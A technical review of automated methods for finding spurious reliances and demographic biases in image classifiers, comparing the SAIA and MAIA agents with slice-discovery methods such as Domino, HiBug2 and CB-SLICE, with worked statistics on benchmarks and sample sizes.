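| Image | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bird in a forest | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Beach without a bird | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

At α = 0.9, the bird in the forest scores no higher than a picture without a bird, so the model is practically a detector of birds on beaches. Few ordinary classifiers depend on one attribute this much. When Bersch and colleagues moved objects from closely related to distant backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points. In the planted models, accuracy falls from over 73% without a discount to between 5% and 25% at the largest discounts. α = 0.5 is the more realistic of the two settings, although halving the score is still a strong effect.

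The 18 kinds of reliance cover five colours, two materials, six settings, one mixed group of object states, two genders and two age groups. The gender and age models come in two versions, one that follows a familiar association, such as ties with men, and one that reverses it.

| Kind of reliance | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 25 | A bus detector that prefers red buses |
| Material | 6 | A vase detector that prefers ceramic vases |
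| Setting | 33 | A bird detector that prefers beaches |
| State | 7 | An umbrella detector that prefers open umbrellas |
| Gender, usual pairing | 20 | A tie detector that prefers ties on men |
| Gender, reversed | 20 | A tie detector that prefers ties on women |
| Age, usual pairing | 10 | A glasses detector that prefers older wearers |
| Age, reversed | 10 | A glasses detector that prefers younger wearers |

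(The lists in the appendix add up to 131 models, one more than the stated 130.)

The planted reliances are easier to find than natural ones. Each can be described in a short phrase, because SigLIP or FairFace has to recognise it, and SAIA's prompt hints at most of them. The prompt suggests looking at settings and demographic traits, and one of its sample answers is about colour. These three kinds account for 118 of the 131 models. SAIA still has to find out which colour or setting a detector relies on. The comparison between methods is fair if the baseline agents received the same hints, but SAIA might do worse on a reliance its prompt didn't hint at.

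The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted reliance. Setting α to 0 would turn off the discount and provide control models without a planted reliance. SAIA might do badly on them, since it is prompted to reveal biases and returns its best conclusion even when none has passed the check. A user would need to know whether a conclusion passed before acting on it.

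### Results with and without the check

Li and colleagues compare SAIA with three other methods and with the right answer:

- **MILAN-style:** a description of the highest-scoring real images, without any experiments.
- **MAIA-style:** an agent with SAIA's tools and language model that stops at its first conclusion.
- **Ten agents:** ten independent runs of the MAIA-style agent, from which they keep the description with the highest predictiveness score.
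- **Ground truth:** a correct description of the planted reliance.

The second comparison isolates the check, and the third addresses the possibility that SAIA does better only because it gets several attempts.

SAIA's average predictiveness rises over the ten rounds at both strengths of reliance, ending well above all three baselines and approaching the score of the correct descriptions. Scores are lower for the weaker reliance. Li and colleagues found the same upward trend for each kind of attribute. At α = 0.9, the scores level off early, while at α = 0.5 they fluctuate in the first rounds, take longer to settle and gain more overall. This makes sense, since a weak reliance produces a smaller difference between the two groups of pictures, which makes a wrong hypothesis harder to tell from a right one.

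The score of the correct descriptions is a practical ceiling, but it can be below 1 because the image generator may leave out part of a prompt or FairFace may get someone's age wrong. In principle, a description could score above this ceiling by capturing such errors, for instance if SigLIP labels orange buses as red.

As SAIA revises its hypotheses about a detector, it appears to try different ideas rather than reword one. Li and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar its hypotheses for the same detector were, and found an average similarity of 0.073. The hypotheses were more varied than the correct descriptions of all the benchmark models, which had an average similarity of 0.094 even though they concern many different objects. But irrelevant hypotheses would also be varied, so this is little evidence that SAIA's hypotheses are good.

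### Whether better scores mean better descriptions

SAIA revises its conclusions until they pass a test on ten images predicted to score high and ten predicted to score low. The predictiveness score comes from nearly the same test, so the rising curves could overstate how much SAIA learns about the detector, either because conclusions pass by luck or because both tests miss the same errors.

Luck inflates the final score if it is calculated from the same pictures that SAIA used to decide whether to stop. As a simplified example, suppose that every description has a true predictiveness of 0.70, so later rounds are no better than the first, and that SAIA stops as soon as one set of 20 pictures gives a score of at least 0.80. The average recorded score would still rise from 0.70 in the first round to about 0.83 by the tenth, because SAIA stops when it gets a high score by chance and otherwise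 tries again.

It is unclear how much luck in the self-check affects the reported scores. According to the main text, the self-check uses images generated by Flux, while an appendix lists DALL-E 3 as the generator for "the evaluation". If "the evaluation" means the predictiveness score, the final grade uses fresh images and luck in the check doesn't carry over to it. But Li and colleagues describe their curves for the separate kinds of attribute as average self-evaluation scores, so at least those may come directly from the check.

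The comparison with ten agents is good evidence that SAIA's lead is not mostly luck. If ten descriptions all have a true predictiveness of 0.70, the highest of their ten scores will average about 0.85, slightly above the 0.83 that the same calculation gives for SAIA. Choosing the best of ten therefore benefits from luck at least as much as stopping early does. The ten agents also complete ten full investigations, while most of SAIA's runs take two to four rounds. If both methods were graded the same way, SAIA's lead must come mostly from something other than luck. The most likely explanation is that the failed pictures help it choose better hypotheses.

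New images wouldn't remove the shared blind spots. If an image generator tends to put men in offices, "corporate settings" will look like a good description of a suit detector that relies on men. SAIA could pass its own check with this description and then get a high predictiveness score, even if the score came from a different generator with the same tendency. The description would predict the detector's behaviour on generated images but give the wrong reason for it. Someone who acted on it might collect more photographs of suits outside offices and still have a detector that misses women in suits.

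A two-alternative forced choice test avoids both problems because it involves no images. GPT-4 read the true reliance and two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from a baseline, and chose the description closer in meaning to the true reliance. It judged each pair ten times. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's description in 59%, 60% and 62% of the comparisons with the three baselines, where 50% would mean no difference. The preference was weaker at α = 0.5.

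Li and colleagues give margins of error of 2 to 3 points, about right for 1,300 independent choices per baseline. But the ten choices for each detector all compare the same two descriptions, and GPT-4 will often repeat its first answer. If each detector counts only once, the margin grows to more than 8 points, and the 59% result is barely distinguishable from chance. All three results favour SAIA, which is somewhat reassuring, but they rely on the same SAIA descriptions and so aren't independent.

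A 60% preference could mean that SAIA's description is clearly better for a fifth of the detectors and equally good for the rest, where GPT-4 has to choose at random, or that it is better for 60% and worse for 40%. Most of SAIA's runs took at least two rounds, which means it rejected its first conclusion, roughly the one the MAIA-style agent would have returned. If these revisions had usually replaced a wrong attribute with the right one, the preference would probably have been larger. Many of them probably improved the wording or swapped one partly right description for another.

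Li and colleagues don't report the share of the 130 detectors for which SAIA named the planted attribute, even though they know the right answer for every model. That would be the most useful figure. They also don't compare GPT-4's choices with those of human judges. The 2AFC test supports the claim that SAIA's check of its own conclusions makes its descriptions more accurate, but it suggests a smaller benefit than the predictiveness curves do.

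### Reversed gender and age pairings

Without running any experiments, a language model can guess that a tie detector favours men, and it would be right for the planted model with the usual pairing. Good results on these models may therefore partly reflect the language model's existing assumptions about people. The reversed models control for this because the stereotype leads to the wrong answer when the tie detector favours women, and only the experiments can correct it.

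At both strengths of reliance, SAIA's descriptions of the reversed models have lower predictiveness scores than its descriptions of the usual models, though they improve over the rounds. Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the language model behind the agent, whose priors may limit the hypotheses it proposes and lead to confirmation bias. They also found that the image generator almost always draws a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie", so an agent that doesn't explicitly request images of women may never see the detector's highest scores.

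The image generator may also lower the score of a correct description. To test "prefers ties on women", it has to generate ten images of women in ties, and each time it generates a man instead, the description is likely to lose a point. The right comparison is therefore the score of the ground-truth descriptions on the same reversed models. If that score also drops, part of the gap is due to the images and not to SAIA's reasoning.

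Planted demographic biases pose another difficulty because FairFace needs a face. Under the scoring rule, a detector biased toward cats with women presumably gives a lower score to a cat on its own as well as to a cat with a man. An agent that compares cats alone with cats held by people will find a large difference and may conclude that any person raises the score. To find the role of gender, it has to keep a person in the picture and change only who that person is. SAIA did this in the run on suits, but only in its second round.

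The results on the reversed models matter most for an audit because these models are the benchmark's closest match to a bias that nobody thought to measure. An agent is more useful for finding such a bias than for checking a suspected one. A team that wants to know whether its classifier associates ties with men can measure this directly, with a few hundred photographs and no agent.

An easy way to measure how much the stereotypes contribute would be to give the language model only the object's name, ask it to guess the reliance, and score the guess like any other description. SAIA's gain over that guess on the usual pairings would be the contribution of its experiments. The MILAN-style baseline is close to this test, but it also includes the highest-scoring photographs.

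### Two attributes at once

Real classifiers can depend on more than one cue. Li and colleagues built ten more detectors from five pairs of attributes: red buses in cities, ties on men in offices, wooden benches on beaches, vases with flowers in homes, and aprons on women in kitchens. For each pair, one detector gives its full score only if both attributes are present (AND), and the other gives it if at least one is present (OR).

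| Detectors | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| AND | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| OR | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| OR | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The difference on the AND detectors is large, but with only five models, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value just under 0.05. On the OR detectors, SAIA's single success is no evidence of an advantage.

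The predictiveness score helps explain why the check works for AND and fails for OR. Take the incomplete description "prefers wooden benches", and suppose that one of the ten wooden benches and one of the ten other benches happen to be on a beach:

| Detector | Wooden benches that score high | Other benches that score low | Predictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden AND on a beach | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 |
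| Wooden OR on a beach | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 |

On the AND detector, the incomplete description does hardly better than chance, and the only wooden bench with a high score points to the missing attribute. On the OR detector, the same description passes easily and SAIA stops. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help much, because few of them would show a beach. SAIA would have to keep looking after finding a good answer, for example by testing only benches that aren't wooden to see which still score high.

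Li and colleagues also suspect that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute, and they propose a branching search that would force it to look for others. However, stopping early can't explain the three OR detectors for which SAIA found neither attribute. For the bench detector, it reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Li and colleagues point out that such benches are often wooden, so SAIA seems to have picked up a feature that occurs alongside the real one. When images can score highly in two separate ways, the high-scoring images have less in common, and SAIA can more easily settle on an incidental feature.

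This failure matters for repairs, because removing one of the two cues leaves the classifier relying on the other.

### A failing or biased image generator

Every check relies on generated pictures, so Li and colleagues also tested how SAIA handles generator failures. In the first test, they replaced half of SAIA's prompts with empty text, which made the generator produce pictures unrelated to the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach.

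The paper doesn't report how often the agent's final conclusion was still correct. An unrelated picture is also the easiest failure to detect, because the object is usually missing. A picture that follows most of the prompt but keeps the old background is much harder to detect. The vision-language model that checked edits for *Peel, Don't Whack* missed many faulty ones.

The second test used a detector that scores ties higher when men wear them. Whenever SAIA's prompt contained "a person", Li and colleagues changed it to "a man" in a fixed share of cases and to "a woman" in the rest. They tried shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and SAIA correctly identified the detector's reliance on gender every time. It needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly men, because almost all the ties then scored high and the results gave little sign that gender mattered.

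The replacement affected only prompts that left the gender open. Once SAIA considered gender, it could still use the prompt "a woman wearing a tie" to make the comparison. A generator that draws men even when the prompt specifies a woman would be a greater obstacle. The test also used a single detector, whose bias matched the usual association of ties with men, so the language model's expectations pointed to the right answer. Testing a detector that responds more strongly to ties on women, with a generator that favours men, would show whether SAIA can overcome both the language model's expectations and the generator's bias.

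When the generator doesn't follow a prompt, SAIA often edits one of the high-scoring real photographs instead. But these photographs come from ImageNet, which may contain few examples of an unusual combination, and the image editor, InstructDiffusion, also makes errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SAIA is less reliable for rare concepts because its performance depends on the quality of the generated images.

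## Biases that agents reported in pretrained models

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran MAIA on ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, and Li and colleagues ran SAIA on CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. These are widely used models in which nobody had planted a bias. The agents reported that the models favoured particular settings, camera angles and, in one case, a dog's coat colour. None of these findings shows that a model works worse for one group of people than for another, although both agents' prompts suggest looking for such biases.

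### MAIA's search through ImageNet classes

For this search, MAIA receives the name of one ImageNet class and uses the probability that ResNet-152 assigns to that class in place of a unit's activation. MAIA's task is to find settings where the probability is high but the images cover only part of the class, and settings where it is low even though the object is present. The prompt lists gender, ethnicity, context and breed as possible kinds of bias.

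The prompt also keeps the rule about updating hypotheses only when activations rise, which is unhelpful in a search for images with low scores.

The clearest result comes from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, in which MAIA looked for labrador retrievers that the classifier was likely to mislabel and picked out black ones. This suggests that the classifier favours yellow labradors. Both colours are normal for the breed, so this would be a fault, but the article gives no error rate for either colour.

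The low probability could also come from the scores of other classes, since a class's probability depends on all of them. ImageNet includes the flat-coated retriever, a breed that is usually black. Suppose a yellow labrador gets a "labrador" score of 9 and a "flat-coated retriever" score of 6. If no other class matters, the probability of "labrador" is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%. For a black labrador, the "labrador" score might stay at 9 while the other also rises to 9, which lowers the probability to 50%. The problem would then be that the classifier can't tell black labradors from flat-coated retrievers, not that it needs yellow fur to recognise a labrador, and the repair would be different. MAIA could distinguish these explanations if it received the scores before they were converted to probabilities.

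A quick first check would be to sort the 50 labrador photographs in ImageNet's validation set by colour and count the errors for each colour, though so small a sample could confirm only a large difference.

For the class "flagpole", MAIA found no preference, and the classifier responded uniformly to the images MAIA tried. MAIA is prompted to reveal biases, so it is useful that it can also report finding none. However, the most obvious thing to vary is the flag, and MAIA's image generator can't reliably leave it out. If all the test images included a flag, MAIA couldn't have found out whether the classifier relies on flags.

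The project page also uses the class "tench", a freshwater fish, to illustrate questions about systematic bias in a model's predictions. A natural test for this class would compare images of the fish in water with images of the same fish in an angler's hands.

Rott Shaham and colleagues call the search "a preliminary demonstration" on that page. In the paper they call it exploratory and say it surfaces "only broad failure categories". They report no error rates for the cases MAIA found and don't compare its findings with those of a person or a simpler method. Its findings, such as the one about black labradors, are therefore best treated as hypotheses that still need testing.

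### SAIA's findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder and a YOLOv8 model trained to detect objects for self-driving cars. CLIP's score is the cosine similarity between its vectors for an image and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". The score would be 1 if the vectors pointed in the same direction and 0 if they were at right angles. YOLOv8's score is its confidence that a given object is in the image.

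SAIA reported these preferences, among others:

- **Teachers:** CLIP gives higher scores to teachers in classrooms.
- **Scientists:** CLIP gives higher scores to scientists in traditional laboratories.
- **Pedestrians:** YOLOv8 gives higher scores to pedestrians when there is a crosswalk.
- **Bikers:** YOLOv8 gives higher scores to bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

Nobody knows which biases these models actually have, so Li and colleagues tested the descriptions on real photographs. They compared the average scores for photographs with and without each attribute. The table also includes a finding for wine glasses.

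| Model and concept | Generated images, with / without | Gap | Real images, with / without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.42 |

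Li and colleagues see this as strong support for SAIA's findings, because every gap also has the expected sign on real photographs. If the attributes had no effect and the photographs were a fair sample, the chance of all five gaps having the expected sign would be 1 in 32. But the sizes of the gaps agree much less well. On real photographs, CLIP's gaps shrink by a third for scientists and by five sixths for wine glasses, while YOLOv8's gap doubles for pedestrians and grows fivefold for bikers.

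The scientist result is the most consistent, because both scores are almost the same on generated and real images. For teachers, whether the image is real or generated affects the score about as much as whether the teacher is in a classroom. Real images of teachers outside a classroom average 0.23, slightly more than generated images of teachers inside one.

### Why the gaps change on real photographs

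The gaps on generated images may be overestimated, because some conclusions pass SAIA's own check partly by luck. If the averages in the table come from the images used in that check, the gaps should shrink on new images, as they do for CLIP.

This can't explain YOLOv8, whose gaps grow. One possible reason the gap shrinks for bikers is that image generators often don't follow instructions about the camera angle. If some pictures meant to show a biker from the front actually show one from behind, the two groups become more alike. A person sorting real photographs can see the angle and group them correctly. To test this explanation, someone could re-sort the generated pictures by the angle they actually show and recalculate the averages.

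Real photographs with and without an attribute may also differ in other ways. A generated biker usually fills much of the picture, but bikers and pedestrians in street scenes may be distant, blurred or half hidden behind a car. If the pedestrians without a crosswalk were also farther from the camera, YOLOv8 would give them lower scores whether or not it relied on crosswalks. The size of the drop on real photographs makes such a difference more likely. The average score for pedestrians is 86% lower without the crosswalk on real photographs, compared with 39% lower on generated images. The 86% drop is close to the 90% cut in the stronger of SAIA's planted reliances.

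The choice of real photographs therefore matters, but Li and colleagues describe it only briefly. They used SAIA's explanations to select images that contained or lacked the attribute, but they don't report how many images they used, where the images came from, how much the scores vary, or whether the person choosing knew the scores. The example photographs they print are the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each concept. If the averages cover only such photographs, they would differ even for an attribute that had no effect.

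The variation matters most for the smallest gaps. Suppose YOLOv8's scores for generated bikers have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each average comes from ten pictures. The standard error of the gap would be 0.2 × √(2/10), or about 0.09. A gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance, while the gap of 0.21 for pedestrians would be more than twice the standard error. Li and colleagues normalise the scores in the paper's main illustrations, so readers need the raw averages in the appendix to see how small the biker gap is.

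Painting out the crosswalk in the same photograph would separate its effect from that of the pedestrian's size and distance.

### A shifted score, a changed label and a group served worse

People may call a model biased because its score shifts, its label changes, or it performs worse for a group of people, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

SAIA's findings all concern shifts in scores. On generated images, the shift is clear for pedestrians and plausible for the three CLIP concepts, but the biker result could be noise. On real photographs, the shift for wine glasses almost disappears.

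Some of these shifts may not be faults. A teacher on a beach looks like anyone else on a beach, so the classroom may be the best evidence in the picture that the person is a teacher. But a pedestrian is still recognizable without a crosswalk, and a self-driving car must detect people wherever they cross the road. Li and colleagues say that SAIA's goal is to find dependencies, and they leave users to judge whether those dependencies are harmful.

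A shifted score doesn't change the label if the correct class still scores highest, as with the invented cow on sand. CLIP assigns a label only when it is given several texts to choose from. The released CLIP models multiply each similarity by 100 before converting the results to probabilities, so a gap of 0.05 could be large. If the score of a competing text stayed the same, this gap would multiply the odds in favour of "teacher" by e⁵, or about 150. But a classroom probably also raises the score of "student". Whether the label changes depends on all the texts in the list, and Li and colleagues measured only one text per concept.

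YOLOv8 comes closer to supporting a claim about labels. By default, its software ignores detections with a confidence below 0.25. Real pedestrians without a crosswalk have an average score of 0.07, and scores can't be negative, so at most about 28% of them can have reached 0.25. Those with a crosswalk average 0.49, and no score can be above 1, so at least 32% of them must have reached it. The true difference is probably much larger than these limits require. At the default setting, YOLOv8 must have missed a larger share of the pedestrians without a crosswalk in these photographs, though not necessarily because the crosswalk was missing.

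For bikers, the averages are 0.18 from the preferred angles and 0.03 from other angles, both below the cut-off. At most 12% of the bikers seen from other angles could have reached it, and possibly none of those seen from the preferred angles did. Li and colleagues could answer the question for both concepts by reporting how many people YOLOv8 detected in each set.

MAIA's result on labradors is also about labels, since MIT CSAIL says black labradors are likely to be misclassified. But without error rates, we can't tell how often this happens.

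| Finding | Score shifts | Label changes | Group of people served worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, black labradors | No figures published | Claimed, no error rates | Not tested |
| CLIP, teachers and scientists | Supported | Not tested | Not tested |
| CLIP, wine glasses | Weak on real photographs | Not tested | Not tested |
| YOLOv8, bikers | Weak on generated images | Possible, not reported | Not tested |
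| YOLOv8, pedestrians | Supported | Likely in the chosen photographs | Not tested |

A preference for crosswalks could still lead to worse service for a group of people. As an invented example, suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians at crosswalks and 80% elsewhere, regardless of who they are. People in one district have many crosswalks and use them for 80% of their crossings. In another district, there are few, and people use them for only 50%:

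- First district: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%
- Second district: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

The detector misses people in the second district more often even though it doesn't respond to any of their traits. An agent that generated pictures of different people at the same crosswalk would find no difference. Measuring the harm requires data on where people cross the road, which experiments on the detector alone can't provide.

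### No demographic finding on a pretrained model

Li and colleagues, Rott Shaham and colleagues, and MIT CSAIL report no findings about gender, race or age in ResNet-152, CLIP or YOLOv8. SAIA's results on such traits come from its benchmark, where 60 of the test models had a planted reliance on gender or age. Those results show that the agent can sometimes find a strong demographic preference, but they aren't evidence that CLIP or YOLOv8 has one.

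They also don't show that CLIP and YOLOv8 are free of such preferences. SAIA stops once a conclusion passes its check, so it may find that CLIP prefers scientists in laboratories and never compare men with women. CLIP might prefer both laboratories and men. To find out, a user would have to ask about gender directly and keep the laboratory the same in every picture.

For comparison, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which Li and colleagues cite as evidence of known weaknesses in vision models, measured how accuracy differed between groups in commercial gender classifiers. A claim that a model works less well for some groups needs this kind of evidence, with correct and incorrect results counted for each group.

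### How many images a demographic claim needs

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of photographs of one group and 85% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation for the number of images per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 0.90 and 0.85, this is

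n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

SAIA's check uses ten images per side. With ten images per group, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 6%, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups don't differ at all. Larger differences need far fewer images:

| Accuracy in the two groups | Images needed per group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | About 680 |
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
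| 90% and 70% | About 60 |
| 90% and 40% | About 10 |

(The formula is only rough for samples as small as ten.)

An agent that tests many traits needs more images. If it tests ten independent traits at the 5% level and none of them matters, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each trait at the 0.5% level keeps the overall chance below 5%, but increases the number of images needed in the 90% and 85% example from about 680 per group to about 1,160.

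Comparing scores instead of counting errors takes fewer images because a score carries more information than a right or wrong answer. If the scores in both groups have standard deviation σ and the averages differ by δ, the approximation becomes

n = 2 × 7.85 × (σ / δ)²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two groups' scores takes about 16 images per group, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63. Ten images per group are enough to detect a difference of roughly 1.25 standard deviations, so an agent's small experiments can detect a large shift in the score, which is mostly what SAIA and MAIA look for. Changing only the person in otherwise identical pictures can further reduce the number of images needed, because setting and lighting no longer add to the variation. But this comparison still measures scores, and a classifier can give a group lower scores without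 making more errors on it.

Generating 680 pictures of each group would be easy, but the result would apply only to generated people. If the generator tends to draw older people indoors and younger people outdoors, a difference in accuracy might come from the setting. Supporting a claim about real use requires photographs from where the model will run, with correct object and group labels. The photographs must also be reasonably independent, so 680 frames from one car's drive past the same few pedestrians would not be enough.

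## Finding failure slices in labelled images

While MAIA and SAIA get most of their evidence by generating and editing images, slice discovery methods use existing photographs. They run the classifier on labelled images it did not see in training and return groups of images on which it does badly, usually with a description of each group. They are fixed pipelines, although most recent ones use a language model for some steps.

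*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, defines an error attribute as one for which

error rate on class y with the attribute ≫ error rate on class y without it

Eyuboglu and colleagues mention classifiers that detect collapsed lungs partly by the chest drains used to treat them. Such a classifier misses collapsed lungs more often in patients without a drain, so "no drain" is an error attribute for the class "collapsed lung".

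Finding the attributes associated with errors would only take counting if every image came with a list of its attributes, but most datasets have no such lists. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) distinguish two approaches to this problem. "Slice-then-tag" methods group the images and then describe the groups, while "tag-then-slice" methods describe every image and then count errors.

### Domino

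Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, groups first. It uses CLIP to turn each image i into a vector zᵢ, so that similar images get similar vectors. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group j has its own share of the images, its own typical appearance (a normal distribution over the vectors), its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. The fit maximises

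Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where yᵢ is the correct label of image i and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

Suppose two groups of equal size contain only cows, and a new cow photograph looks equally typical of both. The classifier misses 10% of the cows in the first group and 80% in the second, and it misses the new one too. With γ = 0, the photograph is equally likely to belong to either group. With γ = 1, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the second group, or 89%, and with γ = 2 they rise to 64 to 1. A larger γ therefore groups the missed cows together, but if it is too large, the images in a group will have nothing in common except the mistake.

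To describe a group, Domino averages the vectors of its images and subtracts the average vector of its most common class. For a group of cows the classifier missed, the subtraction removes what all cows share and may leave something like "beach". Domino then returns the phrase whose vector has the highest dot product with the result. It can only return phrases from a list prepared in advance, and some make little sense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", which Chen and colleagues cite from an earlier evaluation.

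### Precision@10

To test such a method, researchers need a classifier whose failure slices they already know. Precision@10 then measures how well the discovered slices match the known ones. For each known slice, it finds the discovered slice whose ten most typical images include the most members of the known slice, and averages the results:

Precision@10 = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (members of known slice i among the top ten images of discovered slice j) / 10

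Here m is the number of known slices. Suppose a cow classifier is known to fail on beaches and at night, and a method returns three slices:

| Discovered slice | Beach cows in its top ten | Night cows in its top ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

Slice A is the best match for beaches and B for night, so Precision@10 is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. Slice C doesn't lower the score. A method could add fifty more useless slices without penalty, and a lucky match might even raise its score. Precision@10 also doesn't depend on anything below the top ten or on whether the description is right.

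Eyuboglu and colleagues compared Domino, their method for finding failure slices, with earlier methods on 1,235 tests built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The tests used both trained models and simulated predictions. Domino identified 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it reached a Precision@10 of 0.639 for slices caused by rarity or wrong labels, about twice the score of the next-best method.

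But for slices caused by a correlation, which matter most for spurious features, simply sorting the images by correct label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model. This is plausible. If a classifier misses cows mainly when there is no grass, then most of the cows it misses are already cows without grass, and further clustering can only split them up.

Domino described these slices fairly well. It ranked the right name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 41.0% of them, and put the name in the top ten for 55.4%.

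### Keywords from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, skip the clustering. Their method, Bias-to-Text, captions the images of a class, extracts keywords from the captions of the misclassified ones, and uses CLIP to score each keyword:

score = similarity to the misclassified images − similarity to the correctly classified images

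If captions of the blond people a classifier misses often mention "man", and "man" fits those photographs better than the ones it classifies correctly, the keyword gets a high score. The method can also detect changes in style. If a classifier trained on photographs fails on drawings, "illustration" may get the highest score.

The second term keeps common words from scoring high. "Hair" probably appears in most captions of faces, but it fits the correctly classified images equally well, so its score stays near zero. However, the method can only find features that appear in the captions, and captions rarely include details such as slight blur or a low camera position.

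Captioning models can also add their own biases. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) shows a group of misclassified women for which Bias-to-Text gave the keyword "native" and Domino gave "man". Neither word helps to explain the errors, and someone who trusted "native" might collect the wrong photographs.

### Enumerating combinations of tags

HiBug2 tags every image and then measures the classifier's accuracy on every combination of tags. To choose the tags, it asks GPT for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as lighting. GPT also compares pairs of images from the dataset and suggests attributes on which they differ. HiBug2 then sets a fixed list of possible tags for each attribute.

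The difficulty is the number of combinations. With n attributes of m tags each, the number of slices that use up to k attributes is

Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ C(n, i) · mⁱ

Combining up to three tags from 20 attributes with four tags each gives 80 + 3,040 + 72,960 = 76,080 slices. HiBug2 shortens the search by dropping any slice with fewer than ten images, along with all its narrower slices, because adding a condition never makes a slice larger. If only eight photographs show cows on a beach, no more than eight show cows on a beach at night, so HiBug2 drops the first slice and doesn't check the second. It can't drop slices for having high accuracy, because the classifier may do well on beaches in general and fail on beaches at night.

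Chen and colleagues report that this search is 510 times faster than an exhaustive search. HiBug2 then discards each slice on which the classifier does better than on a broader slice containing it. Chen and colleagues found about 500 failure slices for CLIP.

Testing this many small slices will produce false alarms. Suppose 10,000 slices remain, each with ten images, and the true accuracy is 90% on all of them. The chance that a given slice shows 60% or less is 1.3%, so about 130 slices will look like serious failures by chance. Ranking slices from the lowest accuracy up, as HiBug2 does before a repair, puts these near the top. Retesting the slices on a second set of labelled images would remove most of them.

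### Slices from a classifier's own concepts

In the methods so far, a separate model describes the failures, and its descriptions may say little about how the classifier reached its prediction. Konforti and colleagues avoid this by using a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts, such as "black bill" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Users can change a predicted concept and see how this affects the label.

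Their method, CB-SLICE, looks only at misclassified images. For each one, it sets every concept to absent and to present in turn and measures how far the label probabilities move:

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) · D(ŷ with concept i absent, ŷ) + cᵢ · D(ŷ with concept i present, ŷ)

Here cᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i, ŷ is the original set of label probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE keeps the ten most influential concepts for each class and clusters the images by these concepts, using a mixture model inspired by Domino's. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

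CB-SLICE shows whether the model misread a concept or made the wrong prediction from concepts it had recognised correctly. In one test, the model had to add two handwritten digits, and 90% of the training images of 1 and 1 were red. It misclassified every validation image of 1 and 1 that wasn't red. CB-SLICE found that the model had recognised both digits, but few training images showed them together without the red, so it needs more of those images. In another slice, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so it needs better training on recognising digits.

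CB-SLICE can only find what has been labelled as a concept. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used 112 concepts for the birds and added four for the backgrounds, so the labels already included the spurious feature, the background.

Most classifiers in use are not concept bottleneck models. Training one to stand in for an ordinary network can introduce new faults, so a failure slice found in the concept model may not exist in the ordinary network. On photographs of cats and dogs, the ordinary network recognised 76% of the dogs photographed indoors, while the two concept models recognised 48% and 42%.

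### A comparison on four datasets

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with Domino, HiBug2, GEORGE, Spotlight and k-means. GEORGE clusters the classifier's activations within each class, Spotlight searches for regions where the loss is high, and k-means groups images by similarity alone. The table gives Precision@10 for a concept model whose two parts they trained one after the other.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 (adapted) | GEORGE | Spotlight | K-means |
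|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
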